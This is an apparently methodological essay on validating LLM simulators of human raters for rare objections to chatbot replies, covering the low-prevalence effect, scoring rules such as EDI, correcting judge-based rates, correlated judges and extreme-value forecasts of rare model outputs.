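People who search for something rare often miss it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when targets appeared in 1 percent of trials instead of 50 percent. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* credits Wolfe and colleagues with bringing it into research on visual search. It also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners.

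The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that helped was to insert bursts of frequent targets and tell people whether they were right, and this also increased false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. If that also happens to people reading chatbot replies, they would miss a larger share of dangerous doses in ordinary traffic than in a sample where such doses are more common.

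Scarcity can also have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues reported in 2018 that people sorting dots into blue and purple began to call purple dots blue once blue ones became scarce. Big Think describes two further versions of the experiment. When threatening faces became less common, people started to see harmless faces as threatening. When clearly unethical research proposals became less common, people acting as an ethics board objected to proposals they would previously have accepted. This widening of a category, called prevalence-induced concept change, suggests that raters would object to more mild jokes in ordinary traffic than in a sample enriched with worse material.

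Whether rarity makes people more or less willing to report something seems to depend partly on feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes a large online study in which volunteers judged images of skin lesions. When they learned after each image whether they had been right, rarity made them more reluctant to report disease. Without feedback, it made them slightly more willing, though the change was not statistically significant. A possible explanation from *When experience does not promote expertise*, on detecting fake IDs, is that people without feedback notice they have hardly used a category lately and stretch it to cover more cases.

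Raters of chatbot replies rarely receive feedback, and there is no correct answer to give them about a contested joke. Concept change is therefore the more likely problem for judgments of taste, although the skin-lesion result suggests that the change may be small. Drifting attention is the more likely problem for hidden errors. So enrichment could make the same panel better at noticing dangerous doses but more tolerant of cruel jokes.

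These two changes call for different responses. A reviewer who overlooks a dose because she is bored has not judged it acceptable, so the verdict she gives when alert is the better standard for the simulator. But nobody can say that a rater was wrong to mind a joke more when she had read little else that was offensive. Since users will see the joke among ordinary replies, the researcher should try to learn how people react to it there.

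A simulator that judges each reply in a separate call has no other replies in its prompt, so the mix of replies can't affect its judgments. Its measured hit rate can still change with the mix, because the human raters' standard changes.

### Keeping the standard steady

The researcher can start by not telling raters that the sample is enriched. It is fair to warn them that some replies may be upsetting, and everyone can get the same general notice. Warning raters about concept change is not enough to prevent it, because Levari and colleagues found that the change persisted even when they warned people and paid them to resist it.

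Adding another 1,700 unflagged replies would bring the mix in the enriched sample closer to real use, lowering the share of vetoes from 6 to about 2 percent. It would triple the number of ratings, but also reduce the standard error of the hit rate from 5 points to about 2.3.

The researcher can also measure the effect of adding difficult replies by randomly assigning raters to groups in which 2, 6 or 20 percent of the replies are difficult. Every group should include the same 25 test replies, some with hidden errors and others that are borderline jokes. With 200 raters per group, each group gives 5,000 ratings of the test replies. Suppose the borderline jokes draw objections in 6 percent of ratings in the 2 percent group but only 3 percent in the 20 percent group. The larger share of difficult replies has then halved the human objection rate for these jokes, and the researcher should use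 the 2 percent group's ratings of such jokes as the standard. If the groups agree closely, the researcher can combine their ratings.

Each rater should see only one mix, because in the skin-lesion study, a run with feedback in which few images showed disease made people more cautious in the next run. Short sessions may help keep attention from drifting. Researchers should also avoid telling raters after each reply whether others agreed with them, since that would push them towards the majority and shift their standard.

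### The same questions for people and simulator

The researcher has to ask the open question before the direct one. Once a rater has read "Could this reply harm someone with a medical condition?", the researcher can no longer learn whether she would have thought of that risk herself. She should therefore not be able to change her first answer after seeing the direct question, and the researcher should record the objections she volunteered separately from those she gave only when prompted.

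Asking the direct question about harmless replies too gives an estimate of how many objections the question itself creates. If 4 percent of raters say that a reply about the capital of France could harm someone with a medical condition, and 6 percent say so about the diet drink, only the difference of about 2 percentage points suggests a real concern.

The simulator should receive the same questions as people do, in the same order, with its first answer kept in the prompt for the second. It should also get the same options, including "could go either way", and the same background about who will read the reply. If people answer the open question and the simulator answers the direct one, the simulator may appear to reproduce an objection it would not have raised unprompted. If the formats are swapped, it may appear to miss an objection because it wasn't asked directly, just as patients leave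 out symptoms they aren't asked about.

Asking the human raters and the simulator both questions also shows what kind of miss has occurred. Suppose the dietitian raises the danger of aspartame in answer to the open question, while the simulator objects only when asked about medical conditions. The team may be able to recover this objection by always including the direct question, if it can tolerate the false alarms. If the simulator still finds no harm when asked the direct question, the team could try naming phenylketonuria in the prompt.

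## Scoring a simulator on rare objections

Once people and the simulator have answered the same questions about the same replies, a researcher can test whether the simulator objects to the replies people object to, whether it objects as often as they do, and whether relying on it leads to the same decision. A simulator can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

Suppose a company delays a chatbot's release if people would veto more than 0.5 percent of its replies. In the running example, people would veto 1 percent, so the company should delay the release. The table compares people with four simulators.

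| | Vetoes per 10,000 replies | Human vetoes caught, out of 100 | Veto rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | | 1.0% | Delay |
| Simulator in the running example | 70 | 20 | 0.7% | Delay |
| Simulator that vetoes at random | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | Delay |
| Simulator with no false alarms | 40 | 40 | 0.4% | Release |
| Simulator with many false alarms | 400 | 95 | 4.0% | Delay |

The random simulator has exactly the right veto rate and leads to the right decision, but is useless for finding bad replies. The simulator with no false alarms catches twice as many vetoes as the one in the running example, but is the only one that leads to the wrong decision. The last simulator would work well as a filter before human review, but it overstates the veto rate fourfold.

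Studies of simulated survey respondents often test only one of these things. Kumagae and Kaneko distinguish work that pairs each simulated answer with a real person's from work that compares only the overall share of each answer. Weather forecasters also check the rate separately. For ECMWF, the European weather centre, a basic measure of a model's quality is whether it produces an event as often as the event really occurs. The usual figure is the frequency bias, the number of forecast events divided by the number of observed ones. The simulator in the running example has a frequency bias of 70 / 100, or 0.7.

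### The forecaster's dilemma

Counting how many of the replies people vetoed a simulator also vetoes measures its misses but not its false alarms. A simulator that objects to everything gets a perfect score on a test set made up only of vetoed replies, such as a company's file of past incidents, and one that objects too often can outscore a better simulator.

Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and show it in a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know in advance and a larger part that is luck. The outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The perfect forecaster predicts the knowable part, and the "extremist" always predicts 2.5 more than that.

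| Forecaster | Mean error, all outcomes | Mean error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist does worst overall but best on the extreme outcomes. Extreme outcomes are usually due partly to unpredictable luck. When the outcome is 2, the knowable part averages only about 0.67, so on average the perfect forecast is 1.33 too low and the extremist's is 1.17 too high. This bias toward the extremist is worst when events are hard to predict. When luck plays little part, the perfect forecaster does best on the extreme outcomes too.

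A researcher can safely group cases by forecast instead of outcome. If a simulated panel gives a group of replies a 2 percent objection probability, about 2 percent of human ratings of those replies should be objections. The always-objecting simulator fails this check because people accept 99 percent of the replies it objects to.

### Weighting the scale instead of the outcome

Keeping all the ratings but making errors on real objections count for more also distorts the scores. Suppose 2 percent of raters would give a reply the worst rating, a 5, and a simulator has to output the probability of a 5. The penalty for each rating is the squared difference between that probability and what happened (1 for a 5, 0 for anything else). The table gives the average penalty under three ways of counting, and lower is better.

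| Stated probability of a 5 | Only the 5s count | 5s count 50 times | All ratings count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0200 |
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.0196 |
| 51% | 0.240 | 0.495 | 0.2597 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.980 | 0.9800 |

A scoring rule is proper if nobody can improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. Lerch and colleagues explain that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. Counting only the 5s favours a simulator that always predicts a 5, and counting each 5 fifty times favours one that reports a 51 percent chance of a 5. The simulator that reports the true figure is favoured only when all ratings count equally.

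Threshold-weighted scores avoid this by attaching the weights to points on the scale, fixed in advance, so that a rating's weight never depends on what the rater turned out to say. For ratings from 1 to 5, the score is

penalty = sum over k = 2 to 5 of w(k) × (P(k) − O(k))²

where P(k) is the simulator's probability of a rating of k or worse, O(k) is 1 if the real rating was k or worse and 0 otherwise, and w(k) is the chosen weight. With all the weight on k = 5, this reduces to the last column of the table. Ratings of 1 to 4 still count, because they penalise a simulator that expected a 5.

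In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, a score of this type restored the right order. With all the weight on outcomes in the top 5 percent, the perfect forecaster's penalty was 0.018 and the extremist's was 0.575. But the forecaster who always predicted the same thing had a penalty of 0.019, barely worse than the perfect forecaster's.

The same weakness shows in the last column above, where a simulator that gives a 5 zero probability scores 0.0200 and one that gives the correct probability scores 0.0196. That difference would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 800 ratings. A logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes ruling out an outcome much more heavily. If the simulator gives a 5 a probability of exactly zero, as some of Doudkin's personas did with rare answers, a single 5 makes the penalty infinite.

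Weighting a score towards the far tail doesn't necessarily make a test more sensitive. When Lerch and colleagues compared a correct forecast with a slightly wrong one, tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score were much better at telling them apart than tail-weighted tests. That advantage depends partly on one forecast being exactly right, and no simulator is exactly right.

These scores require probabilities. Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt existing scores for single predictions to focus on extremes. A researcher whose LLM judge answers only yes or no therefore has to look at hits and false alarms together.

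### An index that survives rarity

Forecasters have looked for one number that combines hits and false alarms without shrinking to nothing as events become rare. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, propose

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

where F is the false alarm rate, H is the hit rate and ln is the natural logarithm. EDI, the extremal dependence index, is 0 for random guessing, where H equals F, and approaches 1 as misses disappear. In the running example, ln F is −5.29 and ln H is −1.61, so

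EDI = (−5.29 + 1.61) / (−5.29 − 1.61) = 0.53

EDI uses only the hit rate and false alarm rate, so it doesn't change when the same simulator is used on a batch with fewer bad replies. Kappa for this simulator fell from 0.23 to 0.06 when the base rate dropped from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, while EDI would be 0.53 at both base rates.

The logarithms deal with a different problem, which is that the hit rate usually falls as a researcher restricts the count to more serious objections, because the worst cases are harder to pick out. The false alarm rate usually falls too. Suppose that with a stricter definition, H goes from 30 to 9 percent and F from 1 to 0.01 percent. Both rates have been squared, so their logarithms double and EDI stays at 0.59. EDI measures how fast the hit rate falls compared with the false alarm rate. When Ferro and Stephenson checked rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in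 Scotland against 6,266 gauge readings, the hit rate fell towards zero as they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, but the index settled near two-thirds.

EDI also distinguishes the simulator in the running example from the one that catches 80 of the 100 vetoes with 480 false alarms. The two have the same kappa, but the second has an EDI of 0.86.

However, the index is 1 whenever there are no misses, so a simulator that vetoes 9,999 of the 10,000 replies and passes one harmless reply gets a perfect score. Ferro and Stephenson therefore recommend recalibrating before computing the index and reporting the original frequency bias separately. Here, recalibrating means moving the simulator's cut-off until it vetoes as many replies as people do. A judge that gives only yes or no has no cut-off to move, so its EDI of 0.53 is harder to interpret.

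A symmetric version, SEDI, adds terms for 1 − F and 1 − H and comes to 0.55 in the running example. It can't be calculated if any of the four counts is zero. *PARDIG* (2026), a study of satellite rainfall estimates, reports both SEDI and frequency bias, and a validation study could do the same.

Neither index accounts for cost or severity, and both are imprecise when there are few vetoes. In the running example, Ferro and Stephenson's approximate standard error for EDI is 0.05 with 100 human vetoes and 0.21 with five.

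Legrand, Naveau and Oesting (2021), in *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes*, prefer a measure that is easier to explain. They divide the number of errors by the number of items on which either the forecast or reality was positive. For the running example this is 130 / 150, or 0.87, where 1 is the worst value. A simulator that never vetoes scores 1 and one that always vetoes scores 0.99, so both trivial strategies score badly. But the simulator with 80 hits and 480 false alarms scores 0.86, so the measure hardly separates it from the running example. As events become rarer, the score can also approach 1 for every available forecaster, even one that uses all the information there is.

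### Correcting the rate

If the researcher knows how often a simulator misses and how often it raises false alarms, it is possible to work back from its veto rate to the human one. Let sensitivity be the hit rate and specificity be 1 minus the false alarm rate. The simulator's vetoes are partly hits and partly false alarms, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

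Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. In the running example, the observed rate is 0.7 percent, the sensitivity is 20 percent and the specificity is 99.5 percent, so the corrected rate is 0.002 / 0.195, or 1.0 percent, which matches the true rate.

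If the specificity were 99.3 percent instead, the corrected rate would be zero, because we would expect 70 false alarms, which is the simulator's total number of vetoes. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in specificity, or about 20 replies in 9,900, therefore determines whether the chatbot seems to have a problem. To estimate the specificity with a standard error of even 0.1 percentage points, the researcher would need human ratings of about 5,000 acceptable replies.

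Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance that includes this uncertainty:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here r is the observed rate over n replies, t is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ replies that people vetoed, and c is the specificity measured on m₀ replies that people accepted. With 100 vetoed and 1,000 accepted replies, the corrected rate of 1.0 percent has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. About 85 percent of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity. A researcher therefore needs many more ratings of accepted replies to correct a rate, but more vetoed replies to measure the sensitivity.

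For a simulator this weak, the correction isn't worth making. If the researcher ignored the simulator and had people rate 1,100 randomly chosen replies, the standard error would be 0.3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten ratings of each kind to decide how to divide the rest. At a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, ten acceptable replies would usually contain no false alarms, so a study of rare vetoes needs a far larger pilot.

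*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the same limit in practice. The paper used a model to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs drawn from scientific reviews were similar. In a test, the model had found 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false alarm rate of 3.2 percent. Whenever the observed rate of similar pairs was below 3.2 percent, the paper set the corrected rate to zero. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from under 1 to about 9 percent, so a corrected zero is weak evidence that no pairs were similar.

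Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies when the correction fails. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. In the running example, J is 0.195, so the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by about five. The correction can also fail when one set of error rates is reused for several chatbots. In one comparison on biology questions, J for the judge Mistral Large was 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. Fiedler found that sharing error rates can reverse a comparison and produce a confidence interval that excludes the true value.

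This could easily happen with vetoes. Suppose people would veto 1 percent of chatbot A's replies and 0.7 percent of chatbot B's, but B's faults are more obvious, so the simulator catches 40 percent of B's vetoes and only 20 percent of A's. If the researcher corrects both chatbots' simulated veto rates using the catch rate measured on A, the estimates are 1.0 percent for A and 1.4 percent for B, which wrongly makes B look worse.

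Lee and colleagues argue that the correction stays valid when the mix of good and bad replies changes, provided the judge's answers depend only on whether a reply is truly good or bad. That assumption is doubtful for objections, because a simulator may catch most dangerous doses but hardly any hurtful jokes.

An alternative that Fiedler found more stable, PPI++, starts from the human ratings and uses the simulator only to adjust them:

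estimate = human rate in the rated sample + λ × (simulator's rate in the whole pool − simulator's rate in the rated sample)

The researcher chooses λ to reduce the variance, and λ shrinks towards zero when the simulator is uninformative. In the running example, the simulator's verdicts have a correlation of 0.23 with the human ones, so using the simulator's verdicts can cut the variance by about 5 percent at most. Collecting about 6 percent more human ratings would have the same effect.

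A correction changes only the total, however well it works. It can't identify the 80 misses among the 9,930 replies that the simulator passed.

### From objection rates to vetoes

When any one of several raters can block a reply, small errors in the objection rate become large errors in the decision. If every reply has an objection probability of 2 percent, 50 independent raters will veto

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 63.6 percent of replies

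The models in *StereoTales* gave the worst rating a third as often as people did. If each simulated rater likewise objects a third as often as a human rater, it has a 0.67 percent chance of objecting to a reply, and a panel of 50 will veto 28.4 percent of replies. A 1.3-point difference between the two panels' average objection rates thus produces a 35-point difference between their veto rates.

The simulated panel's error depends on how common objections are. When the objection probability is 10 percent, the human panel vetoes 99.5 percent of replies and the simulated panel vetoes 81.6 percent. At 0.1 percent, the figures are 4.9 and 1.7 percent, so the simulated panel vetoes about a third as many replies as the human panel.

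A single human panel is also an unreliable standard for such decisions. If each panelist has a 2 percent chance of objecting to a reply, two panels of 50 people would reach the same verdict on only about 54 percent of replies, because chance decides whether a panel includes an objector. A simulator that vetoed everything would agree with a human panel on 63.6 percent of replies, more often than a second human panel would. A fairer test would have the simulator state the probability of a veto for each reply and score those probabilities with a proper scoring rule, or would compare its verdicts with those of several human panels.

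### Votes that repeat one another

These calculations assume that raters object independently. Simulated raters often don't, because they come from the same model or from models that miss the same problems. Many of them then object to the same replies, while most replies draw no objections, so a panel with the right average objection rate vetoes far fewer replies than it should.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe a way to calculate this. They let the chance of a given vote vary from item to item according to a beta distribution, with a spread set by the correlation ρ between votes on the same item. For an average objection probability p,

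α = p × (1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p) × (1/ρ − 1)

and the chance that none of K simulated raters objects is

the product, for i from 0 to K − 1, of (β + i) / (α + β + i)

Yang and colleagues used the model to predict the accuracy of majority votes among repeated samples from one model. On a set of difficult comparisons, their predictions were typically off by 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independence and by 0.8 when they used the measured correlation. The table applies the same model to vetoes by 50 simulated raters. Its correlations come from studies of judges' errors in choosing the better of two replies, so it shows only how large the effect could be.

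| Source of the correlation | ρ | Replies vetoed at 2% | Replies vetoed at 0.67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes | 0 | 63.6% | 28.4% |
| Ten judges based on five open-weight models | 0.21 | 19.0% | 6.8% |
| Three frontier judges from different companies | 0.56 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| One Qwen3 model, sampled repeatedly | 0.94 | 2.5% | 0.8% |

At a correlation of 0.21, a panel vetoes less than a third as many replies as it should, even when its average objection rate is exactly right. Sampling one Qwen3 model 50 times produces hardly more vetoes than sampling it once.

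The middle two correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The three frontier judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right in 91 to 93 percent of comparisons but made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. More accurate models are therefore not necessarily more independent. Models shared fewer errors across the two groups than within each group, so a mixed panel provided more independent evidence, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier judges alone.

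Researchers often summarise such dependence as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

Hossain and colleagues' ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. Human errors also overlap, but less, and the human groups were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

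The effective number describes how precisely a panel measures an average, so it does not belong in the veto formula. Fifty votes with a correlation of 0.21 count as 4.4 effective votes. With a 2 percent chance each of objecting, 4.4 independent raters would veto about 8 percent of replies, compared with 19 percent in the table.

A single average correlation can also hide the pattern of errors that matters most. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. The opposite pattern is possible under a veto rule, where one well-informed judge catches an objection that all the others miss.

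Correlated objections among simulated raters are not always a fault, because human objections can be correlated too. If people unanimously reject 2 replies in 100 and accept the rest, a human panel of any size will veto 2 percent of replies, and a simulated panel should veto the same two. The researcher therefore needs to know how likely people are to object to each reply, as well as the overall average.

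Errors that judges share also affect the researcher's statistics. When Hossain and colleagues treated ten judges' votes on 100 items as 1,000 independent observations, a difference between two systems looked significant in 79 percent of their resampled tests. When they counted each item once, the difference was significant in 52 percent.

### What to report and where to set the pass mark

A reader can recalculate nearly every measure above from the four counts, so a validation report should always give them. The hit rate needs an exact interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, because the usual approximation is unreliable when there are few vetoes or few hits. For an enriched sample, the report should give both the raw counts and the weighted estimates, with intervals that account for the sampling weights. If the simulator is a panel, the report should also give the number of votes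 and their correlation, as Yang and colleagues recommend.

The report should list misses by severity, because a total can hide the worst ones. If the 100 vetoes in the running example were for 10 dangerous replies, 30 seriously misleading ones and 60 offensive ones, the report might look like this.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Counts | 20 hits, 80 misses, 50 false alarms, 9,850 replies that both accept |
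| Hit rate | 20%, with a 95% exact interval of 12.7 to 29.2% |
| False alarm rate | 0.5%, with a 95% exact interval of 0.4 to 0.7% |
| Misses, dangerous replies | 9 of 10 |
| Misses, seriously misleading replies | 26 of 30 |
| Misses, offensive replies | 45 of 60 |
| Pass mark, fixed beforehand | Hit rate of at least 90% |

The pass mark should depend on the cost of each type of error. Let R be the cost of having a person review one reply, and M the cost of releasing one reply that people would veto. Assuming reviewers catch every bad reply they read, a company has three options for the 10,000 replies.

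| Policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 M |
| Have people review the 70 replies that the simulator vetoes | 80 M + 70 R |
| Have people review everything | 10,000 R |

The simulator is worth using as a filter if a miss costs between 3.5 and about 124 times as much as a review. Below that range, releasing everything is cheaper. Above it, the 80 misses cost more than having people read all the replies. The same simulator could therefore be good enough to screen jokes but far too weak to screen replies about doses of medicine.

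The calculation also works in reverse, to give the hit rate at which the simulator becomes cheaper than full human review:

required hit rate = 1 − (1 − share vetoed by the simulator) × R / (base rate × M)

If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a review and the simulator vetoes 2 percent of replies, the required hit rate is about 90 percent. The share vetoed accounts for false alarms, since each one costs a review. If the company blocks vetoed replies without reviewing them, it should replace the cost of a review with the cost of losing a good reply. If costs differ greatly by severity, each severity level needs its own pass mark.

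The team should also decide beforehand how many vetoed replies it needs to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that the hit rate is above 90 percent, the simulator would have to catch all of 29 vetoed replies, or at least 96 of 100. A simulator with a true hit rate of 95 percent would pass the first test only 23 percent of the time and the second 44 percent, so the team needs a larger test if a simulator that good is to be likely to pass.

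The people responsible for the decision have to choose how much worse a miss is than a review, and write that ratio down before anyone runs the test. The ratings can't settle which ratio is right, and a team that chooses it after seeing the results can always find one that makes them acceptable. In the running example, the simulator is a sensible filter if a miss is 100 times as bad as a review, but it fails by a wide margin if a miss is 1,000 times as bad.

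## Extrapolating to objections the sample did not contain

Every score described so far depends on replies that people have rated. A company with ratings for 1,000 replies may later release 100,000, and the worst of those will probably be worse than anything in the sample. The rule of three gives an upper bound on how common vetoes are among the unrated replies, but it can't show how many people would object to the worst one.

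Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to plan for floods higher than any on record. The largest values of many different quantities follow a few standard patterns, so a researcher can fit one of these patterns to the highest observations and extend it. The result is reliable only if the pattern continues beyond those observations.

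### Floods higher than any on record

In the block maxima method, the researcher divides a record into equal blocks, such as years, and keeps only the highest value in each. If the blocks are large, these maxima approximately follow a generalized extreme value distribution under fairly general conditions:

chance that a block's maximum is x or less = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the typical level of the maxima, σ sets their spread, and ξ (xi) sets the shape of the upper tail. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)), which is the Gumbel distribution.

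Suppose a river's yearly peaks follow a Gumbel distribution with μ = 4 metres and σ = 0.5 metres. The chance of a peak above 6 metres is then about 1.8 percent a year, or about once in 55 years. A hydrologist could estimate this from 30 years of records in which the river never rose above 5.7 metres.

Keeping one value a year discards the second-highest flood of a wet year, even if it was higher than most years' peaks. The peaks-over-threshold method instead uses every flood above a high threshold. The amounts by which floods exceed the threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

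chance that a flood exceeds the threshold by more than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

or exp(−y/σ) when ξ is 0. The table gives the chance that a flood above 5 metres also passes three higher marks, if σ is 0.4 metres.

| Shape of the tail | Above 5.2 m | Above 6 m | Above 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = −0.2 (a fixed upper limit) | 59% | 3.1% | 0% |
| ξ = 0 (exponential) | 61% | 8.2% | 0.7% |
| ξ = 0.2 (heavy) | 62% | 13.2% | 3.1% |

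Most of the data lie just above the threshold, where the three shapes are almost impossible to tell apart. But one shape rules out a 7-metre flood, while another implies that about one in every 32 floods above 5 metres reaches that height.

### A forecast from the ten highest probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to use a small test to forecast how likely a model would be to give an unwanted output to the worst of many thousands of queries. Their method has five steps.

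1. For each test query, find the probability p that the model gives the unwanted output. This can be above zero even if the output never appears in the test.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, but the score has no upper or lower limit, so a line through the scores can't lead to a probability above 1.
3. Rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about 1 in 1,000 reaches the highest score and 10 in 1,000 reach the tenth highest.
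4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln(share of queries that reach a score) = a × score + b.
5. To forecast the highest score among n queries, set the share to 1/n. This gives a score of −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability.

The line comes from the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly exponential, so the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues argue for using this distribution by analogy with the regular way a model's errors shrink during training. They don't prove that the scores follow it, but they check whether the forecasts work.

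Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest probability is 1 percent and the tenth-highest, which estimates the worst of 100 queries, is 0.1 percent. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points alone. A tenfold increase in queries, from 100 to 1,000, reduces −ln p by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line continues, two more tenfold increases reduce it to 3.1 and then 2.0. The forecast is therefore 4.6 percent for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13 percent for the worst of 100,000.

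Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They compared their line, which they fitted to only the top ten scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal baseline |
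|---|---|---|
| Highest probability: average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest probability: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a set probability: average log error | 0.8 | 3.7 |

An average log error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, yet 72 percent of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even these large ratios meant small absolute differences. As the tests grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the line's average error fell from about 2.0 to 1.3, while the baseline's fell by less than 0.1.

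For most of these tests, the researchers could calculate each probability exactly from the model's outputs. A smaller experiment was closer to counting human objections. They sampled 100 outputs per query, or 500 if fewer than ten queries had produced any unwanted outputs, and counted the unwanted ones. The average log error was only 0.17, partly because the probabilities were larger. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest probability would pass one half.

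### When the line does not continue

In all of these tests, the later queries came from the same source as the test queries and outnumbered them by at most a thousand to one. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset. They forecast the highest probability, on any one prompt, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

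They trace the error to several causes. One is chance, because a line through ten points depends heavily on which queries were in the test. Another is the usual way of placing the points, which tends to make the forecast too high even if the true tail is straight. In one of their calculations for a straight tail, fitting the line to 50 points instead of ten cut the expected squared error by more than three-quarters. But in a small test, 50 points may include ordinary queries, where the line doesn't apply.

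The true tail may also not be exponential. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter.

The most serious error occurs when the test lacks a rare kind of query. In an experiment on extracting a password from a model, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attempt and forecast the results for the others. The average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. No statistical method can correct this error if the common queries provide no information about the rare ones.

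Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model until its highest scores lie closer to a line, which greatly improved the forecasts in their experiments. A team cannot do this to the public. It could fine-tune a simulated rater, but this would make the simulator's objections easier to forecast without making them any more like people's.

### Measuring very small probabilities

Counting rare outputs takes many samples. If a model gives an unwanted output once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples will contain none about 95 percent of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20.

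One method alters the model's internal activity so that it gives the unwanted output more often, then weights each output by how likely the original model is to produce it compared with the altered one. An output that the altered model produces 50 times as often as the original counts as one-fiftieth. Sampling weights correct an enriched sample of replies in the same way. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

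Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a query without changing its meaning could change the probability by several powers of ten. The probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence of what happens when users ask the same thing in other words.

For a batch of queries, they calculated the chance that at least one exceeds a given level, just as one calculates the chance that a panel includes an objector. If 1 query in 10,000 exceeds the level, a batch of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one. The researchers tested this on 7,725 reworded queries, using 30 percent of them to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were close. But the set contained 25 versions of each of 309 questions, and they split it at random, so nearly every question had versions in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method works on new wordings, which is easier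 than working on new subjects.

With human raters, the closest equivalent to altering the model is to recruit more people who are likely to object and then reweight, as with the bereaved raters earlier. The weights are much cruder, because a researcher knows how common bereaved people are but can't calculate how likely a given person was to object.

### From a model's outputs to people's objections

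To apply the forecast to people, a researcher would replace each query's probability with the probability that a person would object to a given reply. The researcher would then forecast how many people would object to the most objectionable of 100,000 replies. Jones and colleagues used their method only to forecast the behaviour of models, and nobody seems to have published a test of this extension on human ratings.

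Suppose people have rated 1,000 replies, and the tenth-highest objection probability is 10 percent and the highest is 20 percent. A line through these two points gives a forecast of 46 percent for the worst of 100,000 replies. It also gives a forecast that about 15 of the 100,000 would each draw objections from at least 30 percent of people. For a company with a threshold rule, the number of replies that pass the threshold is more useful than the worst case, and in Jones and colleagues' tests it was also easier to forecast.

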